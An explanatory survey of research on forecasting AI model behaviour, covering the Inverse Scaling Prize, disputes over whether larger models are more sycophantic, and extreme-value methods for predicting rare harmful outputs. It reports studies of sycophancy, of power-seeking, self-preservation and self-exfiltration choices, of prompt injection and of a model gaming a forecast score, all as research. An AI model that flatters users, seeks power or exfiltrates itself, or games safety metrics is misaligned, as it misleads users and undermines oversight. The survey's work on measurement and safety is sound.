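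Canale originally planned only one run with the largest model. That run took far more examples than the two Canale later added as a check, and it had made sycophancy look suddenly harder to correct at that size. With the added runs, the apparent jump disappeared. The training may have partly taught the models how to handle two-option questions. Canale didn't test their written answers, so the results can't rule this out.

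Training meant to change one behaviour can also change another. When Canale trained models to give true answers, their rate of risky answers fell by 16 percentage points on average. So a curve fitted to base models will predict how a finished assistant behaves only if later training has about the same effect on models of every size. Krajewski and colleagues give a similar warning about capabilities, because they fitted their formula to models before this later training.

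In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether weaker models can be used to predict propensities in stronger ones. They asked whether further training on a given dataset would make a model more likely to misbehave in a given way. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. They fitted their forecasting method to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 stronger ones, using datasets not used in the fitting.

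They sampled the models' answers instead of reading probabilities. For each kind of misbehaviour, they wrote 200 questions with one bad option out of four, and drew 20 answers to each at temperature 1. They then scored each case as yes or no, with yes meaning that the share of bad answers rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than it typically did when the same model was trained on harmless data.

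Each measurement used 4,000 answers, so sampling noise mattered little. The researchers estimate that resampling the answers would change only 2.2% of the labels, so using exact probabilities would probably have changed few of them. But they didn't try to forecast the size of the rise, so the study doesn't show whether a continuous target would be easier to predict than a yes-or-no one.

Their method uses a logistic regression with four inputs. Two are how often the weaker models showed the misbehaviour after training and how often the new model already showed it. The other two are ratings from language models that read the dataset and judge how strongly it encourages this misbehaviour, and misbehaviour in general.

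Given one case where misbehaviour rose and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models that forecast directly from a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. Three of them reached between 72% and 76% when the researchers also showed them how the same data had affected weaker models. Results from weaker models therefore provide some information about how stronger ones will behave.

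The new model's existing tendency, used alone, ranked the pairs correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For any one kind of misbehaviour, the cases that rose tended to have started slightly lower. The researchers attribute this largely to the scoring, which measures the gain over the starting rate. The models chose the bad option only about 3% of the time before training, so a lack of room to rise doesn't explain it. Information about the datasets was more useful. Without the ratings of the data, the method's success rate fell from about 80% to 74%. In the results used to fit the method, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation, and differences between models for 19%.

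These forecasts predict how training on 1,000 examples changes a model's choices among fixed options, not how making the model larger would change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a public set of conversations before training. On the multiple-choice questions, this method did at least as well as the alternatives for all four models they tried. When another model tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1's misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full set, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

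## What inverse-scaling and sycophancy results show about the choice of score

When larger models score worse on a measure, a developer needs to know whether they really behave worse and whether the trend will continue. Two episodes from 2022 and 2023 show how much the answers to these questions depend on the choice of score. One was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and the other was a dispute over whether larger models flatter users more. Newer models have replaced those models, but findings published in 2026 still conflict on how size affects sycophancy.

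### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, for tasks on which language models get worse with more training compute. They received 99 entries and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Entrants could not try their tasks on all of these models, which made it harder to fit a task to the quirks of one model family. Eleven entries won third prizes. None won a higher prize, partly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

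| Suspected cause | Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes |
| | Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word |
| | Redefine | Use a new meaning given for a familiar symbol |
| | Prompt Injection | Copy out an instruction without obeying it |
| Imitation of human errors | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often reject |
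| An easier task gets in the way | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern |
| | NeQA | Notice the "not" in a question |
| | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places |
| | Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds something new |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome |
| | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation instead of copying the latest answer |

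Most of these tasks test ability. Prompt Injection comes closest to testing a propensity, since it concerns whose instructions a model follows. The contest is still useful here because its organisers had to choose among the same kinds of score.

They offered four scores. Classification loss rescales the probabilities of the answer options to add up to 1, then averages the negative logarithm of the right answer's rescaled probability. Sequence loss is the negative log-probability of one prepared continuation among all those the model could write. The other two scores measure how the log-odds between two answers differ from one prompt to another. One keeps the sign of the difference and the other drops it. Ten of the winning tasks used classification loss, though their published graphs show accuracy. Prompt Injection used sequence loss.

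Accuracy can exaggerate a trend. In Modus Tollens the right answer was always "Yes", so any general bias towards "No" affected every question. In most model families, accuracy was near 100% for the small models and near 0% for the large ones. A drop in the probability of "Yes" from just above 0.5 to just below it would be enough to produce that result. The larger models did give the wrong answer a higher probability, but the fall in accuracy doesn't show how much higher.

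### When loss and accuracy disagree

Loss can also exaggerate, and it can move in the opposite direction from other scores. Suppose two models answer ten two-option questions and both get the same nine right.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, nine questions | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the right answer, tenth question | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
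| Average loss (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The larger model has a worse loss, the same accuracy, and a better Brier score. It would also be right more often if its answers were sampled, 72% of the time compared with 58% for the smaller model.

The average loss rises because the loss on a single question has no upper limit. The tenth question contributes 6.9 of the larger model's total loss of 8.9. If the model had given the right answer there a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.001, the two models would have had the same average loss. So the direction of the trend can depend on how confidently a model gets one question wrong. This makes the loss useful for studying confident errors, but a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer.

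Prompt Injection is the one winning task where this could have happened without showing up in accuracy. Its loss fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose. McKenzie and colleagues note that growing confidence in wrong answers could cause such a rise, but they think it more likely that the larger models had begun to obey the planted instructions. The highest losses did come from large models trained to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters. Sequence loss can't show which explanation is right, because it measures only how unlikely the right continuation was, not what the model would have written instead.

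### A false trend from log-odds differences

The organisers were more worried about the two log-odds scores. These suit questions about influence, such as how far a user's stated opinion shifts a model's answer. But if models improve with size faster on one prompt than on the other, the difference between the two grows, and larger models can look more easily influenced.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
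|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the right answer, neutral prompt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Log-odds of the right answer, user suggests a wrong one | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of the right answer, neutral prompt | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right answer, user suggests a wrong one | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Here the apparent influence of the user triples, although the large model is more likely than the small one to answer correctly under both prompts. Measured in probability, the gap rises from 11 percentage points to 15 and then falls to 13.5. McKenzie and colleagues therefore asked anyone using these scores to run control experiments showing that the effect didn't come from an unrelated difference between the prompts, such as length, though no winning entry used these scores.

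Something similar can happen with counts. McKenzie and colleagues list an OpenAI study of its Codex models among earlier examples of inverse scaling. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, but the bugs lowered their results more, compared with clean prompts.

The warning applies to recent sycophancy research because Yao and colleagues measure the push toward an answer as a difference in log-odds between two prompts. One of their controls is a sentence that mentions an answer without endorsing it. In their main test, this mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, which means that much of the push came from the answer's letter appearing in the prompt. They also compare models on questions where the models initially favored the right answer by a similar margin.

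Differences in model confidence can also create false trends. A more confident model tends to have larger differences between its logits, so the same pressure can produce a larger shift. To account for this, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, also divide each model's shifts by the spread of its own starting margins when they compare base models with instruction-tuned ones.

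### Trends that reverse

Even a well-chosen score can mislead a developer who extends its trend to larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven winning tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling: Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown and Prompt Injection. On six others, performance fell with size and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On the remaining task, Repetitive Algebra, performance improved throughout.

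The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped trend. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the smallest. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that performance falls while models learn an easier task than the intended one, and recovers once they can do the intended one. On this account, a small model answers at random when a NeQA question asks what a beagle is not. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it confidently gives the wrong answer. A large enough model can also handle the "not".

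The prompt mattered as much as model size. When the researchers added one solved example, the four remaining tasks no longer showed inverse scaling. They also tried examples with written reasoning, and scored the models' written answers instead of the option probabilities. Performance on four tasks then improved steadily with size, and models of every size were almost always right on Modus Tollens.

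A smoother score would not have prevented these surprises, since the loss on Prompt Injection is continuous and still changed direction. A continuous score can reveal a turn before accuracy does, but only after someone trains and tests a model beyond the turning point. A developer whose models are all on the falling side of a U-shaped curve can't tell from any of these scores whether the next model will do better or worse.

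Trends can also reverse while a single model is being trained. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. The largest model got worse at 8 of 12 tasks as training went on, and on 5 of them the decline was steeper in larger models. On the Resisting Correction task, it was among the best models before its performance dropped.

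### Did base models flatter their users?

The sycophancy dispute began with a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, a user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion and then asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. For example, a researcher who thinks that work on language generation is going well might ask whether most of it is on the wrong track. Larger models more often chose the answer the user would prefer. A review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still cites the finding this way.

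Surprisingly, the trend appeared before the models had any training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. There is little reason to expect a base model to predict that the next speaker will share the user's opinion.

The blogger nostalgebraist put the test's questions about language research to OpenAI's models and averaged the probability they gave to the user's side.

| Model | Kind | Average probability of the user's answer |
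|---|---|---|
| curie (smaller) | Base | 48% |
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 93% |

In a more careful rerun in 2023, davinci scored 53.7% and a newer base model, davinci-002, scored 53.5%. An OpenAI employee then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The base models favoured the user's view only slightly, if at all, and size made little difference. Some of the instruction-tuned models showed the strong effect.

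Perez suggested that the two sides might have summarised their results differently. The Anthropic team had counted the share of questions on which the user's answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities. These measures can differ greatly when most probabilities are close to a half, but when nostalgebraist recomputed the results as shares, they hardly changed. The OpenAI base models must therefore have given the user's answer the higher probability on only about half of the questions, and the choice of summary did not explain the disagreement.

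A difference in the prompt didn't explain it either. The original test ended with a phrase introducing the model's choice, and nostalgebraist had left that phrase out. Adding it raised davinci's figure to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%.

One remaining possibility is that Anthropic's starting model was not a pure base model. The company usually trained its models early on to imitate a polite and helpful assistant, which could have taught them to agree. However, the Anthropic paper's description of the model suggests that this step had not taken place. The other main possibility is the training data, because a base model imitates the conversations in it, and people agree with each other far more on some websites than on others. Nobody has tested this on the original models, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

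Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study with a result similar to Anthropic's. It found sycophancy in base versions of PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, increasing with size. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the wider disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. In their own tests, base models gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every model with further training gave up more of its answers. This helps explain why studies of prompts and studies of conversations reach different conclusions. It can't explain the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models, because both tests used the same kind of question.

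### Model size and sycophancy in 2026

The evidence on base models is still divided. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion. They counted a flip when a model's most probable answer was right without the cue and matched the cue once it was added. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times and the instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. For Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, the base model had 1 to 4% as many flips as the tuned model.

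Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five families and also counted flips. In their single-turn test, the firmer post-trained models flipped less often than their base versions. Both studies looked for changes in the most probable letter, so the type of score can't explain the contradiction. Differences in the cues and the wording of the prompts are a more likely explanation.

Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' results. Its base model flipped 5,580 times, more often than its tuned version. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to select part of its training text and write another part. This might have given the base model an assistant's habits, although Gupta and colleagues could not test that. The same influence could also explain why agreement rose steeply with size in the Qwen2.5 base models Canale tested. That rise resembles the one Anthropic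 reported, but it may reflect Qwen's training data more than model size.

In most tests on factual questions, larger finished assistants are less sycophantic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 questions to 14 open models and checked their short written answers, generated by greedy decoding. Their sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that a model changes to wrong ones when the user suggests a wrong answer. The rate fell mainly between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and then levelled off. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

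The wording of the suggestion also had a large effect. Phrasing it as a belief shared by the user and the model ("we think") lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. A trend with model size that appears under one wording may therefore not hold under another.

Seo and colleagues also measured confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. When users suggested the right answer, confidence tended to rise more in larger models, even in the few cases where the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Larger models changed correct answers less often, but tended to be more confident when they did. A developer who used confidence as a stand-in for resistance to users would therefore misjudge how easily these models are swayed.

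Some of the apparent sycophancy of small models is just inconsistency. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study of medical questions, adjusts its sycophancy score to allow for erratic changes of answer. The adjusted score was always lower than the raw one, most noticeably for models under 8 billion parameters, so a raw count can make sycophancy seem to fall faster with size than it does. The adjusted score still fell clearly as Qwen 3 models grew from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, but the trend was weaker in Llama 3.

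De Marez and colleagues show why a count of flips and a log-odds score can give different trends. They tested 56 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one true and one false option. For each question, they measured the model's margin (how far it favoured the true option in log-odds) and how far that margin fell when the user applied pressure. Larger base models started with bigger margins, but their margins fell slightly more under pressure. Larger instruction-tuned models also had bigger margins, and theirs fell less.

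A larger base model's log-odds can shift further under pressure without changing its answer, because it favored that answer more strongly to begin with. Sycophancy would then fall with model size when measured by how often answers flip, but rise when measured by the shift in log-odds. The flip count predicts how often a user would get a wrong answer, while the shift indicates how the model might respond when it favors its answer only slightly. The slight rise in the shift could also come partly from the larger models' more widely spread logits.

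This may help reconcile the factual tests with Anthropic's original result. Larger models usually know facts more reliably, so they are better able to resist a user's suggestion. Questions of opinion have no agreed answer, so greater size need not help in the same way.

A threshold can also make a size trend look stronger. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested six small models that can read images by having them mark how well portraits matched written descriptions. Sycophancy here means giving a generous mark without evidence, and no user's opinion is involved. The graded score is the mark (0 to 1), minus the share of the description's details that the model cited as present, plus the share it cited as missing. The main yes-or-no measure counted a response as sycophantic if the mark was at least 70 out of 100 and the model had cited less than 30% of the details as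 present.

The sycophancy rate, which is the share of marks that were sycophantic, had a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of model size. The graded score had a correlation of −0.74, which could be due to chance with so few models. The smallest model and Google's Gemma 3, about nine times its size, had nearly the same average graded score (0.43 and 0.41), but the smallest model's sycophancy rate was twice as high (22% against 11%). Gemma 3 therefore looks far better when judged by the rate, even though it inflated its marks almost as much on average.

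*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports the opposite trend on difficult problems. Chang gave models maths problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated, and counted how often the models gave that answer. On 100 long problems, GPT-3.5 never gave the user's answer and GPT-5.1 gave it 8% of the time, although GPT-5.1 solved more of the problems (76% against 43%). On an easier set, GPT-3.5 was more sycophantic. Chang argues that a model needs some skill to reason its way to the user's wrong answer, so weak models fail at hard problems in other ways.

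A difference of eight cases to none is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models also differ in generation and training. The figures for GPT-3.5 on the easier set range from 24% to 87% in different parts of the paper, so the magnitude of the reversal is also uncertain.

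## Can probabilities forecast behaviour too rare to appear in testing?

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 prompts and finds no failures can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. If the model then gives ten million answers a day, that limit allows 30,000 daily failures. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30 million test answers without a failure. Replaying ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did, has the same problem. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that people now use these models so heavily that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

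A count of zero also doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Suppose two models refuse the same 1,000 harmful requests, but on its worst prompt, one had a 5% chance of complying and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Both counts are zero, but the first model is far more likely to fail soon after release. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use such probabilities to forecast the highest chance of failure on any single prompt in a larger set. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten, even for sets hundreds of times larger than the test, but the later prompts always came from the same source as the test prompts.

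### A line through the ten highest scores

The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. The researchers convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in ten billion has a score of −3.14, a probability of 0.01 has a score of −1.53, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line through the scores never leads to a probability above 1.

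Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a standard convention gives the highest score a share of 1/1,001, the second highest 2/1,001, and so on. The researchers take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Putting this into the equation gives

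log(1/n) = aQ + b
−log n = aQ + b
Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability for the worst of n prompts is then e^(−e^(−Q)), which reverses the conversion.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the line through the ten highest scores has a slope of −4 and an intercept of −16. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 16)/(−4) = −1.12, and the probability is about 0.05.

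| Number of prompts (n) | Score of the worst prompt (Q) | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.85 | 0.00000003 |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.27 | 0.00006 |
| 10,000 | −1.70 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

The model would show the behaviour in about 1 in 16,000 answers to the worst test prompt, but the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 prompts will produce it in about 1 in 20 answers.

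The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, and about one prompt in 38 million would exceed it. This forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the line passed through the same point for the worst test prompt, a slope of −3 would give one prompt in 2.7 million, and a slope of −5 would give one in 540 million. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would change less, to 12% and 2% respectively. Ten scores are few for estimating a slope, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

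They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces one.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S approaches a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues defend choosing the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Searching through more prompts is a little like training for longer. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but testing is needed to show whether a given model's scores follow one.

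### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, used them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

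Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. It extrapolates from typical prompts rather than from the worst ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
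| Share of worst-prompt forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-prompt forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but barely improved the baseline.

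A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's forecasts are too low 34% of the time, rather than the 50% expected of an unbiased method, so they lean towards caution.

To study propensities, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write forced-choice items about power-seeking (41 items), self-preservation (33) and self-exfiltration (33), which means copying the model's weights or important information to somewhere outside its developer's control. Each item had one misaligned option. The model also wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that make a model act as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. The researchers wanted to know how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose the misaligned option under the worst system prompt. They pooled the three traits in their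 averages, so the results don't show whether one trait is easier to forecast than another.

| Average error in the forecast probability | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Items where no test prompt made the misaligned option the likelier one | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Combined scores for random sets of ten items | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The middle row matters most, because a developer who has already seen a misaligned choice doesn't need a forecast to know that one is possible. On the items in that row, the error is nearly three times as large as over all items, and the line's advantage over the baseline is smaller. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting combined scores, such as a system prompt's average over ten items. The line was much better at forecasting the share of system prompts that would make the misaligned option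 the more likely one, with an average error of about a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline.

These forecasts could also help testers decide where to focus their effort. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used a cheap model and an expensive one to write harmful prompts, and forecast which would find the worse prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

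### An exact sentence, a keyword or a sample

Most results on dangerous information concern the probability that a model produces specific text chosen in advance. The researchers measured elicitation probability in three ways, and the choice of measure affects how much compute a forecast takes and what it means.

| Measure | Cost for each prompt | Quantity forecast | Average error (orders of magnitude) |
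|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one exact harmful sentence | One run of the network | Worst prompt | 1.7 |
| Probability of a keyword, given the words before it in that sentence | One run of the network | Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 |
| Share of sampled answers containing the keyword | 100 to 500 full answers | Worst prompt | 0.17 |

Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring what Jones and colleagues want to know, but it also takes by far the most computation. For 10,000 prompts, computing the probability of an exact sentence takes 10,000 runs of the network, while sampling requires the model to write at least a million answers.

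The smaller error for sampling doesn't show that sampling makes forecasts ten times as accurate, because the two methods measure quantities with very different ranges. The probability of an exact sentence can vary over dozens of orders of magnitude from prompt to prompt, whereas a share measured from 100 answers can't be lower than 1% unless it is zero. The sampling experiment also used only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and at most 10,000 later prompts. It is fairer to compare the line with the simple assumption that the worst test prompt will remain the worst. That assumption had an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three, against a factor of 1.5 for the line. When no test prompt produced the behaviour more than half the time but a later prompt did, the line predicted this 75% of the time.

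Sampling brings back part of the original problem, because a prompt that never produces the behaviour in the sample has an estimated probability of zero, which has no finite score. The line therefore needs ten prompts that produced the behaviour at least once, and where the researchers had fewer than ten, they raised the number of answers from 100 to 500. The probability of an exact sentence can support a forecast even if the model has never written anything harmful, but the forecast applies only to that sentence. For the forced-choice items, where the whole answer is one letter, the two approaches measure the same thing, though the model's choice of letter may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended situation.

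### When the test set lacks the worst kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they started with, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running them all. They expect the trend to continue beyond that range. They didn't study what happens when prompts change after release, as they do when people who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences or ordinary users find new uses for it.

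An independent test produced worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real users' prompts from WildChat that were labelled toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a further 2,050 prompts, a set only about eight times as large.

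Their analysis splits the forecast error into parts:

forecast − true value ≈ chance + curvature − missing prompts.

The chance part of the error arises because the test prompts are a random draw. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts too high on average. This may be partly why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the true relationship also causes error. The forecast will be too low if scores climb faster among very rare prompts than the line predicts, and too high if they climb more slowly.

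The third part can only make a forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that reliably defeats the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. About ten would appear among 100,000 prompts after release. The scores of ordinary prompts may contain no sign of the trick, so no method based only on those prompts can predict its effect. Jones and colleagues used prompts that came from a single set of instructions for each substance, which probably made such tricks less likely to appear than they would be among real users.

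Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. They can train on this error because the forecast depends smoothly on the model's weights. The danger is that training could make a low forecast accurate by making the test prompts riskier. In an early experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore block any update to a score that would directly raise the risk.

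With that restriction, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts while barely changing the model. A model can learn to do well on this kind of score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, which a score based on the first token would miss. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. But the training needs many examples of the risky prompts, so it can't prepare a model for tricks that no one has discovered yet.

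### Measuring small rates with fewer samples

Better estimates of each prompt's elicitation probability would remove the need to rely on an exact sentence. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, makes such estimates cheaper by drawing answers from a model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the misbehaving model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activity. They sample k answers from it, x₁ to xₖ, and calculate

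estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the altered model's probability of writing it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered model once in 10, and that the original is 1,000 times less likely than the altered model to give any particular harmful answer. A thousand samples from the original would probably contain no harmful answers. A thousand from the altered model would contain about 100, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate would be 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.0001. In practice the weights vary. If the altered model's harmful answers are unlike the original's, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate, so Angell and colleagues search for a version of the altered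 model that keeps this variation low.

They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples for each prompt and found that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested two open models for sycophancy, using 20 leading questions and a judge that graded each answer from 0 to 100. An answer counted as sycophantic if it scored at least 50 for both sycophancy and coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The benefit was greater for sycophancy than for invented facts because sycophantic answers were rarer. So the technique works for a propensity judged from whole written answers, although it requires the model's weights.

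A single answer to each request can miss harmful behaviour that repeated sampling finds. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The wording of a request mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safety training. In one case, a rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Even a precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

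Angell and colleagues applied the same kind of extreme-value calculation to the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. They also divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request appeared in some form in both groups.

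### Estimating a rate over random prompts

If the answer is fixed and the prompts vary, the rare event is a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in very small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often greedy decoding would produce a particular next token when the input was a string of randomly drawn tokens. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these probabilities with about four billion runs for each kind of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

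Two approaches estimate how often a model would produce a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The best version of activation extrapolation splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records would yield more than four billion artificial ones. In a comparison, importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both beat ordinary sampling.

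Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding a single failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but estimating how often that output occurs is easy if we treat the outputs as random.

A reassessment reached a less settled ranking. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had measured errors with the formula

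loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

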